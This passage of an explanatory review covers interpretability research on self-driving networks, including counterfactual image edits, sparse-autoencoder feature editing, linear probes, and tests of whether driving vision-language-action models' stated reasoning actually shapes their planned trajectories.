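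The gleams show that the classifier could confuse a coloured building with a traffic light, but not that buildings affected its decisions in the original images. The possible confusion is still useful to know about before the classifier controls a car. A counterfactual image shows a change that would be enough to reverse the decision, and the search may have made the building look very unlike ordinary ones to find it. The natural control is to change the building's list of numbers by the same distance in a random direction.

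STEEX can't test whether the distance to another car matters, because it can't move objects in the scene. It also gives all the cars in a scene the same appearance. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits with a generator that builds a scene from 40 "blobs", each of which roughly corresponds to an object. Each blob has a position, size, shape and angle, and a separate list of numbers for its appearance. The search penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which favours altering only a few blobs.

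For a classifier that predicted whether the car could go left, the search found that moving parked cars closer on the left or adding a double line to the road reversed the prediction. In another scene, the classifier would also have predicted a stop if a second vehicle, not the one directly ahead, had its brake lights on, which Zemni and colleagues had not expected.

Researchers tested whether counterfactual images help people understand a classifier. They trained a "turn right" classifier with a deliberate flaw, so that cars on the left could affect its answer as well as cars on the right. Forty participants studied examples of its decisions, and half of them also saw counterfactual images. Everyone then predicted its answers for new images and described how it worked.

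| | With counterfactual images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| Participants who mentioned "left" | 65% | 0% |

This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers knew what the flaw was. But a third of the participants who saw the images missed it, so a correct explanation isn't always enough for people to notice a flaw.

Both methods explain yes-or-no decisions. To explain a curvature, one can replace the loss with (*y* − *y*\*)², where *y*\* is a chosen target, such as the curvature of a straight path. Zemni and colleagues made a similar substitution to explain a network that outlines the drivable area. The edited image should be compared with the generator's unedited reconstruction of the scene. Jacob and colleagues note that small reconstruction errors change areas outside the targeted region, and comparing with the original photograph would count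 those errors as part of the edit.

Some later methods use other tools to choose or make the edits. *SAFE* (2023) uses a heat map to guide the generator towards the most influential features. The resulting images may be useful, but they can't independently test the heat map. Gagvani and colleagues use a general image editor. An object detector lists what is in the scene, and a vision-language model writes a suitable editing instruction, such as adding a pedestrian only where there is a crosswalk. The planner then receives the original and edited images with the same route and past motion.

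### Removing a pedestrian

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, by removing a pedestrian from real camera images and filling the gap with plausible background. To check the edits, they ran a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones. To measure the effect of the filling itself, they pasted similar patches onto empty road. This changed the models' plans 5–17% as much as removing a pedestrian did.

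They also darkened and tinted each image to look like night, which should not alter the correct plan. On 246 scenes from Singapore, they measured the average distance between the trajectories planned before and after each edit. Removing the pedestrian moved the planned trajectory further than the lighting change did in only 4–23% of scenes, depending on the model.

That comparison is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. The lighting edit is meant to be a matched control for the removal, but it changes every pixel, while the removal changes only a small area. The car was also standing still in most of the scenes, so there was little reason for the plan to change.

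Yang and colleagues therefore gave the models a false speed of 4 or 8 metres per second, and looked only at cases where the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within a metre of the pedestrian's future position. In 15 of the 787 such cases across the six models (1.9%), the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. This is much stronger evidence that the models seldom planned around the pedestrian. The false speeds weaken this evidence somewhat, because a model that receives several frames would get images from a stationary car together with a speed of 8 metres per second.

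The direction of the change mattered as much as its size. SimLingo, a model trained in a simulator, responded to the pedestrian in more scenes than the other five models combined, but its plan moved closer to the pedestrian in 32 of those scenes and further away in 13. A test that measured only how far the output moved would have ranked SimLingo as the most responsive to the pedestrian, without showing that it often steered the wrong way.

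### Concept regions and random patches in SPHINX

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses explanations to decide what extra training a driving network needs. The system breaks the network's internal activations into a few recurring visual concepts, such as road surface or oncoming cars, and maps where each appears in the image. A vision-language model takes these maps and the steering, throttle and brake commands as input and describes what went wrong. Another model then writes new simulated scenes that contain the same problem, and the network trains on them.

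To check the maps, Do and colleagues took a sequence of 13 frames, masked the regions where the most important concepts were strongest, and ran the network again. The steering clearly differed from the original, especially in the early and middle frames. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly placed patches, two per frame, and the steering barely changed.

The comparison is the right one, but it uses a single sequence, and 13 neighbouring frames are too alike to count as 13 independent tests. Do and colleagues report no statistics. Two random patches could easily land on sky or buildings, so they would need to try many random placements per frame to show how often random patches do as well as the concept map.

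Around the eighth frame, the original and masked curves came together as the network turned sharply, with a steering value close to −1.0. Do and colleagues think the overall shape of the scene determined the steering at that point. The output may instead have reached the end of its range, which is usually −1 in driving simulators. If the network's internal total was far beyond what a full turn needs, a mask could shrink it considerably without changing the steering command. Measuring the total before the function that limits it would distinguish the two explanations.

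Extra training on the new scenes raised PilotNet's completion rate on a set of dangerous scenarios from 22% to 86%. Training on scenes generated by two other methods gave rates of 58% and 42%. This is good evidence for the whole system but only indirect evidence for the concept maps, because the other methods differ from SPHINX in many ways. Running SPHINX with random regions in place of the concept maps would show how much the maps contribute.

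### The same evidence in simulation and reality

Developers test driving networks in simulators because dangerous situations are rare on real roads. A network might steer correctly in both a real scene and its simulated copy but use the lane lines in the real scene and an oddity of the sky in the simulated one. Simulator tests would then be a poor guide to how the network drives on real roads, and comparing the steering commands would not reveal the problem. Safaei and colleagues propose also comparing which image features the network uses in each scene.

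For each image *x*, their method searches for an altered image *x*′ that shifts the steering output by 0.1. It minimises

(*s*(*x*′) − *s*\*)² + *w* × mean|*x*′ − *x*| + λ × TV(*x*′)

where *s* is the steering output, *s*\* is the target, and TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. Of the altered images that achieve at least 80% of the shift, it keeps the one with the smallest change. The map of changed pixels is the evidence map, and the score is the mean squared difference between the real and simulated maps on a coarse 16-by-16 grid.

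The search changes pixels directly, so it could produce adversarial patterns that have little to do with the road. Safaei and colleagues therefore tested it on a network whose cue they knew. They retrained one copy of the steering network to steer by the brightness of a small patch in the top left of the image. They trained a second copy on images with the same patch but made its brightness uninformative, so that copy had to keep using the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch's brightness to match the original network's steering, and both copies agreed with the original equally well.

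The evidence maps distinguished the patch-reading copy from the road-reading copy. The patch covered 4.9% of the image. It contained 3.5 times as much of the evidence as its area would predict for the patch-reading copy, and 0.7 times as much for the road-reading copy. The patch-reading copy's maps also differed from the original network's about twice as much as the road-reading copy's did. This is a strong result for the method, although a patch in the corner is easy to separate from the road, and a false cue on the road would be a harder test.

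Safaei and colleagues then compared 96 real images with simulated-style versions from ten image generators. Pairs that agreed more in steering had, if anything, slightly less similar evidence (the rank correlation between steering agreement and the difference in evidence was 0.22). When they measured evidence with gradients instead, on images from two other scenes, the two measures of difference had a correlation of only 0.13 for the steering network. The difference in evidence is therefore too unreliable to identify which simulated image is at fault. Safaei and colleagues recommend using a large difference as a reason to examine a scene more closely, but not treating a small one as proof that the simulation is safe to rely on.

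### From one frame to a drive

All of these image tests are open-loop. In closed-loop driving, a large effect on one frame can have almost no effect on the drive.

Suppose a mask raises the curvature by 0.005 per metre for one frame, in a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. The car travels 0.67 metres before the next image. Over that distance, the error moves the car about 1 millimetre sideways (½*es*², where *e* is the curvature error and *s* is the distance) and changes its heading by about 0.2 degrees. The network can correct both using the next unmasked images.

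If the mask stays in place for a full second, the same formula gives a sideways movement of 1 metre. But this assumes that the network does not react as the car drifts. Suppose it steers back towards the middle with a curvature of 0.01 for every metre off centre, and also straightens the car's heading. This correction cancels the mask's effect when the car is half a metre to the right, and the car then drives straight at that offset, although a test on one image would suggest a turn with a radius of 200 metres.

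The test can also miss a feature that the network relies on. When a car is exactly in the middle of a straight road, a network that follows the lane lines outputs a curvature of zero. It may also output zero when the lines are masked, so the test finds no effect. But if the network relied only on the lines, the car can't correct itself without them, and a gust of wind will start it drifting out of the lane.

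A driving test has to let the network steer in a simulator while a mask covers the same object in every frame, moving as the object moves. The control is a set of drives with masks of the same size elsewhere in the image. One can then compare how far the car strays from the middle of the lane, or how often it leaves the road, in the two sets of drives.

The same applies to the pedestrian tests of Yang and colleagues, who compared single plans of 2.5 seconds. A car makes new plans continually as it approaches a pedestrian, and a model that does not slow down in one plan may still brake in a later one, when the pedestrian is closer and fills more of the image. Only a closed-loop test can measure whether it would brake in time.

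## Finding and editing concepts inside a driving network

A heat map shows where the influential pixels are but, as Motzkus and Bernhard point out, not what the network has learned to represent. It could mark the ditch beside Pomerleau's dirt road without showing which feature of the ditch mattered. A heat map also can't pinpoint a concept that affects the whole image, such as rain, even if the network steers more gently because of it.

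To find out which concept mattered, researchers examine the network's internal activations. Researchers could interpret ALVINN's hidden units one at a time, but a single unit in a larger network may respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept has its own direction, a fixed pattern of higher and lower activations across many units. Every unit is therefore part of many patterns, and examining one unit alone reveals little.

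### Information that a network contains but may not use

A linear probe tests for a concept the researcher already has in mind. The researcher records one layer's activations for many images, labels each image (1 if there is a car ahead, 0 if not), and trains the probe, a small model, to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations. The driving network doesn't change. If the probe is accurate on new images, the layer contains information about cars ahead.

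*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) warns that decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses it. If one unit is active whenever there is a car ahead, but all its outgoing weights are zero, the probe will be perfectly accurate even though the unit has no effect on the steering.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that follow written instructions. They left the scene unchanged and rewrote the instruction to name a different object within reach. In the two models they probed, the newly named object could be identified almost perfectly from the internal activations. Yet in simulation, those models and two others went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the new one in at most 13%.

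A driving model can also contain information in a form that its planner can't use. Babu, Coors and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token*, studied ORION, which passes its plan through 32 layers as a single list of 4,096 numbers. After the first layer, a probe could identify which of six navigation commands applied with 97.7% accuracy, although those layers did not receive the command as input. Some of that accuracy may come from similar frames of the same route appearing in both the probe's training and test data. When the researchers fed each layer's list directly to ORION's own planner, the trajectory error fell gradually and reached its minimum, 2.11 metres, after the last layer. Newly trained readouts recovered much of the missing accuracy from the first layer's list, so the later layers were partly converting information that was already there into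 a form the planner could use.

Editing the activations tests more directly whether a network uses a concept. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, with models that received lists of vehicles and map data instead of camera images. They trained probes to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. They then added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations for one vehicle, which changed its predicted position, and used another probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for a third.

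The predictions therefore often affected the plan, at least as far as a probe could read it. The experiment did not measure whether the car would have steered differently. Jeon and colleagues also found that the signal for a vehicle about to be hit became strong only in the last second before the collision, too late to avoid it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels, by learning to rebuild each activation from a few reusable parts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard design. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a list of feature activations *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *x̂*:

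*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* and *D* are grids of weights, *b* and *c* are constants, and *f* sets negative values to zero. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, and the columns together make up the dictionary, which is why researchers also call the method dictionary learning. Training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ⱼ

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Both driving studies below use a variant called TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest feature activations and needs no penalty.

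Suppose a layer has three units with activations of 2.2, 1.6 and 0.3, and the dictionary has three features with directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The decoder can produce (2.2, 1.6, 0) as 1 × A + 2 × C or as 2.2 × A + 1.6 × B. The penalty favours A and C, because their activations add up to 3 instead of 3.8. The reconstruction loses the third unit's 0.3 either way, because every feature direction is zero for that unit.

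### Editing one feature

Once researchers have chosen a layer, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the driving network on many recorded images and save the layer's activations.
2. Train the sparse autoencoder on them, leaving the driving network unchanged.
3. Look at the images that activate each feature most, and label the feature with what they have in common.
4. Change one feature in *z*, decode the result, and let the rest of the network continue from the edited activations.
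5. Record how the trajectory changes.

In the example above, suppose the images that most strongly activate C all show roadworks on the left, and the later layers compute the curvature as 0.004*x*₁ − 0.002*x*₂ + 0.002*x*₃, with right turns positive. We test C by setting it to zero.

| Activations passed on | *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | Curvature (per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2, 1.6, 0.3 | 0.0062 |
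| Reconstruction, no edit | 2.2, 1.6, 0 | 0.0056 |
| Reconstruction, C removed | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0040 |
| C removed, reconstruction error added back | 1, 0, 0.3 | 0.0046 |

Removing C lowers the curvature by 0.0016, which increases the turn's radius from 161 to 217 metres. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the original activations would give a drop of 0.0022, but 0.0006 of that comes from reconstruction error. The edited reconstruction should therefore be compared with the unedited one, or the error should be added back before running the rest of the network.

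### Features in a single-camera planner

In October 2026, Gagvani and colleagues applied this procedure to their single-camera planner, which generates 50 trajectories and chooses among them. Its inputs are the front camera image, four seconds of past motion, and a route instruction to go left, right or straight. The motion and the instruction set the starting values of a list of 384 numbers called the query. Four transformer blocks then add information from the image. The planner uses the final query both to generate the trajectories and to score them, so the query is a good place to look for concepts.

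The group trained the planner on 250,000 samples from Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset and the autoencoder on query activations from all 415,663 training samples. The dictionary for the final query had 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active at once. To test a feature, the researchers raised its activation in the 64 validation scenes where it was already most active:

*z*′ = max(0, *z* + α*s*)

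Here *s* is usually the standard deviation of the feature's activation when it is active, and α went up to 2. The table shows the feature that controlled each quantity best. The average change is measured in standard deviations of that quantity across all validation scenes. A response counts as consistent if the quantity moved steadily in the usual direction as α increased.

| Quantity | Feature | Average change | Scenes with a consistent response | Share of the feature's total measured effect |
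|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sideways position | 326 | +0.43 | 95% | 85% |
| Curvature | 118 | +0.47 | 64% | 74% |
| Braking | 137 | +0.72 | 100% | 72% |

These results show that a single feature can predictably change the planned trajectory. Braking and sideways position responded much more reliably than curvature. But the table shows the best of 340 active features, and the typical feature was much weaker. On a combined measure of control, feature 137 scored 0.48 for braking, but only 68 of the 340 features scored above 0.1 for any quantity.

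Gagvani and colleagues also grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. The four resulting clusters corresponded to slow driving on straight routes, fast driving on straight routes, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route instruction 98.3% of the time. The instruction is one of the planner's inputs, which makes this result less surprising. To measure how much the features depended on the camera, the group ran 9,000 images with every combination of three instructions and two past motions. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the instruction and past motion alone, so even if the images that most activate a feature all show a junction, the feature may be encoding the instruction to turn.

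The researchers then tested whether the features could improve the planner's choice among its 50 trajectories. They trained an adapter, a small network that receives the sparse features, a trajectory and its score, and predicts how wrong the score is. Correcting the scores reduced the average distance between the chosen trajectory and the human driver's by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres from 1.40 metres. The chosen trajectory's average rank by closeness to the human driver's improved from 16.7 to 15.6 out of 50.

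Most of that gain did not depend on the sparse autoencoder. An adapter that received the raw activations reduced the error by 2.74%, and one with an encoder trained from scratch for this task reduced it by 2.86%. The sparse features added only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, or about a centimetre. This suggests that they kept the useful information and perhaps made it slightly easier to use, but it doesn't show that their labels are correct.

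### A traffic-light score that depended on the car ahead

In a July 2026 study, Motzkus and Bernhard analysed two planners that score candidate trajectories. One of them, GTRS, predicts a sub-score for each part of the NAVSIM benchmark's score, including one for obeying traffic lights. The researchers placed the autoencoder just before the parts of the network that compute these sub-scores. Each candidate trajectory has its own activations there, so the active features can differ between turning left and going straight in the same scene.

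They grouped features that responded to similar images and labelled each group from the images that activated it most. Some groups responded to intersections and lane markings, others to following traffic or to straight roads. They linked features to sub-scores using their slope-based estimate of each feature's contribution, and kept only the strongest links in a diagram they call a circuit.

In the circuit, features for a car close ahead influenced every sub-score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner learned this correlation because cars often queue at lights. But a car ahead is a questionable cue, since it doesn't show what colour the light is or whether there is one. In the other planner, iPad, removing the rear camera's image left the feature activations unchanged, so the planner apparently wasn't using that camera.

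The researchers then tried to improve GTRS by setting features 59, 71 and 177 to zero in every scene. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several sub-scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The table shows the planner's NAVSIM results before and after the edit, both with the autoencoder in place.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
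| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524, so the real gain was 0.069. That is substantial for a change that required no retraining, although the car also made less progress. In the examples that Motzkus and Bernhard show, cautious paths in the current lane replace faster, riskier ones, which is consistent with both results.

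The edit did not correct the traffic-light fault. The planner already obeyed almost every light on this benchmark, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers also chose the three features for their influence on the sub-scores, not for what they represent. The result is good evidence that features can be used to adjust a planner, but it does little to show that anyone has understood why the planner drove badly. Removing other sets of three equally influential features would show whether the result depends on these three in particular.

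### Reconstruction and labels

A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on driving. Motzkus and Bernhard measured how much of the variation in the activations each dictionary reproduced, and how the planner scored when it used the unedited reconstruction.

| TopK dictionary | Variation reproduced | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | 0.524 |
| 128 features, 32 active | 98.1% | 0.418 |
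| 256 features, 64 active | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 features, 128 active | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The smallest of these dictionaries lost 2% of the variation in the activations, which lowered the planner's score by a fifth. The planner scored higher with the largest dictionary than with no autoencoder, even though that dictionary reproduced slightly less of the variation than the middle one. Distorting the activations can evidently improve the score by accident, which is another reason to compare the three-feature edit with other edits of the same size.

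An accurate reconstruction can also come from the wrong features, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and used some directions much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones. If driving activations behave similarly, a dictionary may well have features for straight roads and parked cars but none for a child running into the road.

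Labelling a feature relies on human judgement. A person may see a red light in all ten of the images that activate a feature most, but the feature might also be moderately active in thousands of images of brake lights. Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge that not every feature has a clear meaning. Their planner receives images from two moments side by side, and they found two features that both appeared to mean "car ahead" but responded to the car in different frames. A fairer test of a label is whether it predicts when the feature will be active in new images, including ones that activate it only moderately.

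A label that passes an interpretability test may describe a feature that training hardly shaped. On language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some of the weights had to stay at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Successful editing therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder's features match the network's own concepts. The same comparison would be a valuable control for driving, since features from a restricted autoencoder might also make a planner brake.

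### Features that are active without having much effect

As with ALVINN's hidden units, a feature's activation can be a poor guide to its effect. For each of 270 features, Gagvani and colleagues calculated the correlation between the feature's activation and the planner's output across ordinary scenes, then compared it with the effect of raising the feature.

| Quantity | Features where the signs agreed | Correlation between association and effect |
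|---|---|---|
| Final sideways position | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.29 |

Guessing would get about half of the signs right. For sideways position and braking, the association is a useful but unreliable guide to a feature's effect. For curvature it is misleading, which the researchers attribute to the measure's numerical sensitivity. Feature 137 increased braking in every test scene, but it belongs to the cluster for fast driving on straight routes, so someone who labelled it from its cluster would not have expected it to slow the car.

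More detailed evidence comes from language models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how changing a feature affects the output. One used the coefficient of a linear probe, which relates the feature's activation to the output across ordinary prompts. The other used the slope of the output with respect to the feature. For a small change, the slope was typically only 3–5% as large as the probe's coefficient, and the measured effect matched the slope.

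When the researchers removed single features, the slope correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe did badly partly because it read only the last position in the text, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only earlier, which the researchers counted as wrong. In one example, a model was completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an association-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

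These percentages may not carry over to driving, but they make Motzkus and Bernhard's use of slopes to shortlist features look sensible. Slopes are reliable only for moderate edits. When Guo and colleagues changed a feature by five times its highest recorded activation, the slope's prediction was usually wrong by more than half. Researchers therefore still have to edit the shortlisted features by the amount that interests them, measuring the trajectory each time.

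### Whether edited activations are realistic

An edited activation may be unlike anything a real image would produce, just as a black rectangle is unlike anything on a road. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle, although each value is ordinary by itself. They found such shifts with several common editing methods in language models, and even in unedited sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

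The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. But it can also activate normally inactive parts of the network, and these may produce the behaviour the researcher expected. For example, raising a "red light" feature far enough might make a planner brake because any extreme activation leads to braking. The researcher would then learn little about how the planner responds to red lights.

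The edits in the single-camera study carry this risk. Gagvani and colleagues raised each feature in the scenes where it was already most active. In the scene where it peaked, any increase took it above every value in the validation data. It would be safer to raise the feature from a low value to a typical one, or to lower it where it is high. Setting features to zero, as Motzkus and Bernhard did, is less risky. At most a quarter of their dictionary could be active at once, so zero is an ordinary value for most features. Removing three correlated features together could still produce an unusual combination.

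Researchers can also check an edit to a feature against the activations that an altered image produces. Gagvani and colleagues turned green lights red and added stop signs or pedestrians to camera images, then compared how each feature responded with how raising it directly affected braking. If the planner brakes for red lights because of certain features, the features that rise when a light turns red should also increase braking when raised directly. The response and the braking effect went in the same direction in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to the image accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Flaws in the altered images may explain part of the mismatch. In one case, the image editor put a stop sign in an odd place and deleted several parked cars.

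So "red light" is a doubtful label for a feature that has passed only one of the tests. The label is much better supported if the feature rises when the light in the image turns red, if raising it by the same amount makes the planner brake, and if holding it at its green-light value weakens the braking.

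## Whether a driving model's stated reasons explain its steering

Some driving models produce a sentence such as "Nudge left because a van is parked on the right" along with a trajectory. A passenger can understand the sentence without knowing anything about activations or heat maps. It may come from a separate network that describes the driving, or from the driving model itself, which writes it before planning.

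### A separate explainer

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, paired a driving network with an explainer. The driving network computes an attention map of the camera image and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. The explainer takes those two commands and image features as input, and generates a description of the manoeuvre and a reason for it.

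To train the explainer, the researchers asked people to watch 6,984 dashcam videos, imagine being a driving instructor, and write down what the driver was doing and why. The resulting dataset, BDD-X, is still a benchmark, according to *X-Blocks* (2026).

Kim and colleagues wanted explanations based on the driving network's internal state rather than rationalizations that justify its behaviour afterwards. They therefore trained the explainer to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network. In one scene, the driving network attended to a car ahead, and the explainer gave that car's slow speed as the reason. An explainer trained without this matching overlooked the car and generated "because it's turning to the right".

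Human judges accepted 66.0% of the matched explainer's reasons and 64.0% of the unmatched one's, a difference of five clips out of 250. The judges could tell whether a reason suited the video, but not whether it was the network's reason. The researchers acknowledge that the training sentences have the same limitation, because observers, not the drivers, wrote them. The explainer's sentences also have no effect on the steering, because the researchers trained the driving network first and kept it fixed.

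### Reasoning before the trajectory

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs text and an action. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 processes camera images, the car's recent motion, the reasoning, and the trajectory, in that order. Each part can depend on all the earlier ones, so the reasoning can affect the trajectory.

NVIDIA trained the model's reasoning on 700,000 video segments. Each label links a driving decision from a fixed list, such as a lane change, to its causes in the scene. *Alpamayo-R1* explains that labellers choose the causes from the two seconds before the decision, so that the model does not learn to cite events it could not have seen.

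*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the part of the model that generates the trajectory attends to the images, past motion and prompt as well as the stated reasoning. It can therefore get the position of a parked van directly from the images, without using the sentence about it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person, and faithful if it matches what produced the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that language researchers often confuse the two.

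Suppose a car approaches a van parked on the right, at a point where the lane markings bend left. The model outputs the explanation "Nudge left because a van is parked on the right" and a planned path that shifts 0.8 metres left. The table gives invented results for three changes, each made separately.

| Change | Shift to the left |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 m |
| Replace the sentence with "Keep straight because the lane is clear" | 0.8 m |
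| Remove the van from the images | 0.8 m |
| Straighten the lane markings | 0 m |

The model is following the lane markings. Neither the original sentence nor the van affects its path, although the sentence is plausible and describes the scene accurately.

A sentence can also name the right cause of the steering without affecting the steering. If removing the van had reduced the shift to zero, while replacing the sentence still changed nothing, the van would be the cause and the sentence would only report it. The sentence would be useful to an investigator only as long as the parts of the model that write and steer respond to the same things.

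### An October 2026 study of four models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested both the words and the objects they name. They used four models:

- AutoVLA generates its trajectory one piece at a time, as a continuation of its text.
- ORION answers questions about the scene, then passes a list of numbers, not the text, to its planner.
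- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share a design. According to the researchers, the version of R1 they tested had learned only from examples, while 1.5 had also had reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

The test scenes came from two collections of recorded driving, 799 from DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The researchers let each model generate its reasoning and trajectory, then changed the reasoning and had the model generate the trajectory again with the same images, past motion and random seed. They changed the reasoning in five ways: deleting it, replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length, swapping in a decision from another scene, having a language model rewrite the decision (from nudging left to nudging right, for example), and negating the decision with a fixed template.

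They measured the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new trajectories. Since any rewording might move the path a little, they also paraphrased the original reasoning and subtracted the effect of that:

effect = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

If an edit moves the path by 0.7 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the effect is 0.5 metres. For scale, the researchers also measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the averages in metres.

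| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
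| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

In AutoVLA and ORION, removing the reasoning text or making it meaningless had on average about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that gave the wrong decision had about 3%. The larger figure is poor evidence that the reasoning guides these models. They always had proper text in training, so empty text may disturb them because it is unfamiliar, as a black rectangle disturbs an image network.

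Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasoning. The three wrong decisions had 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Yet deleting the reasoning moved the path barely more than paraphrasing it. The model seems to reach much the same path from the images and past motion alone, although contrary reasoning can change it.

It is harder to judge how much the stated reasons change the path. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did. If the movement was sideways, that is more than half the width of a typical lane, but a speed change of only 0.33 metres per second over 6.4 seconds would move the end of the path just as far. Because these figures give distance without direction, they can't show whether the car did what the new sentence described.

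### Removing the object and checking the direction

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues found the object that each model's reasoning gave as the cause and erased it from every camera image, along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA, then let the models generate new reasoning and trajectories.

The new reasoning no longer mentioned the removed objects, so the text depends on the images. The trajectories did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. These examples show that mismatches occur, but the researchers judged the trajectories by eye and give no figures for how far they moved or how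 often they contradicted the text. They also did not remove unmentioned objects as a control.

The researchers counted mismatches in the unedited scenes. Whenever the reasoning committed the car to going left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and scenes | Ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
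| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the measure may underrate them. Their reasoning often describes small movements within a lane, which the curve of the road can mask. A car that moves half a metre to the right within its lane on a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres will still be about 3 metres to the left of its original heading after 60 metres.

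Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) ran into this problem in *Drive the Thoughts* when they built automatic checks of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning. The checks became more accurate when they compared the path with the lane instead of using raw coordinates. Human checkers found that the trajectory matched the stated manoeuvre in 74 of 100 cases with sound reasoning. Many of those cases were simple lane keeping, so this result is not directly comparable with the 46% figure, but 46% probably understates how often Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory matches its stated manoeuvre.

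### Agreement without influence

AutoVLA's trajectories nearly always matched the text it generated, but changing the meaning of that text barely changed the trajectories. The text and the trajectories may both come from the same image features, in which case they will match even if neither affects the other.

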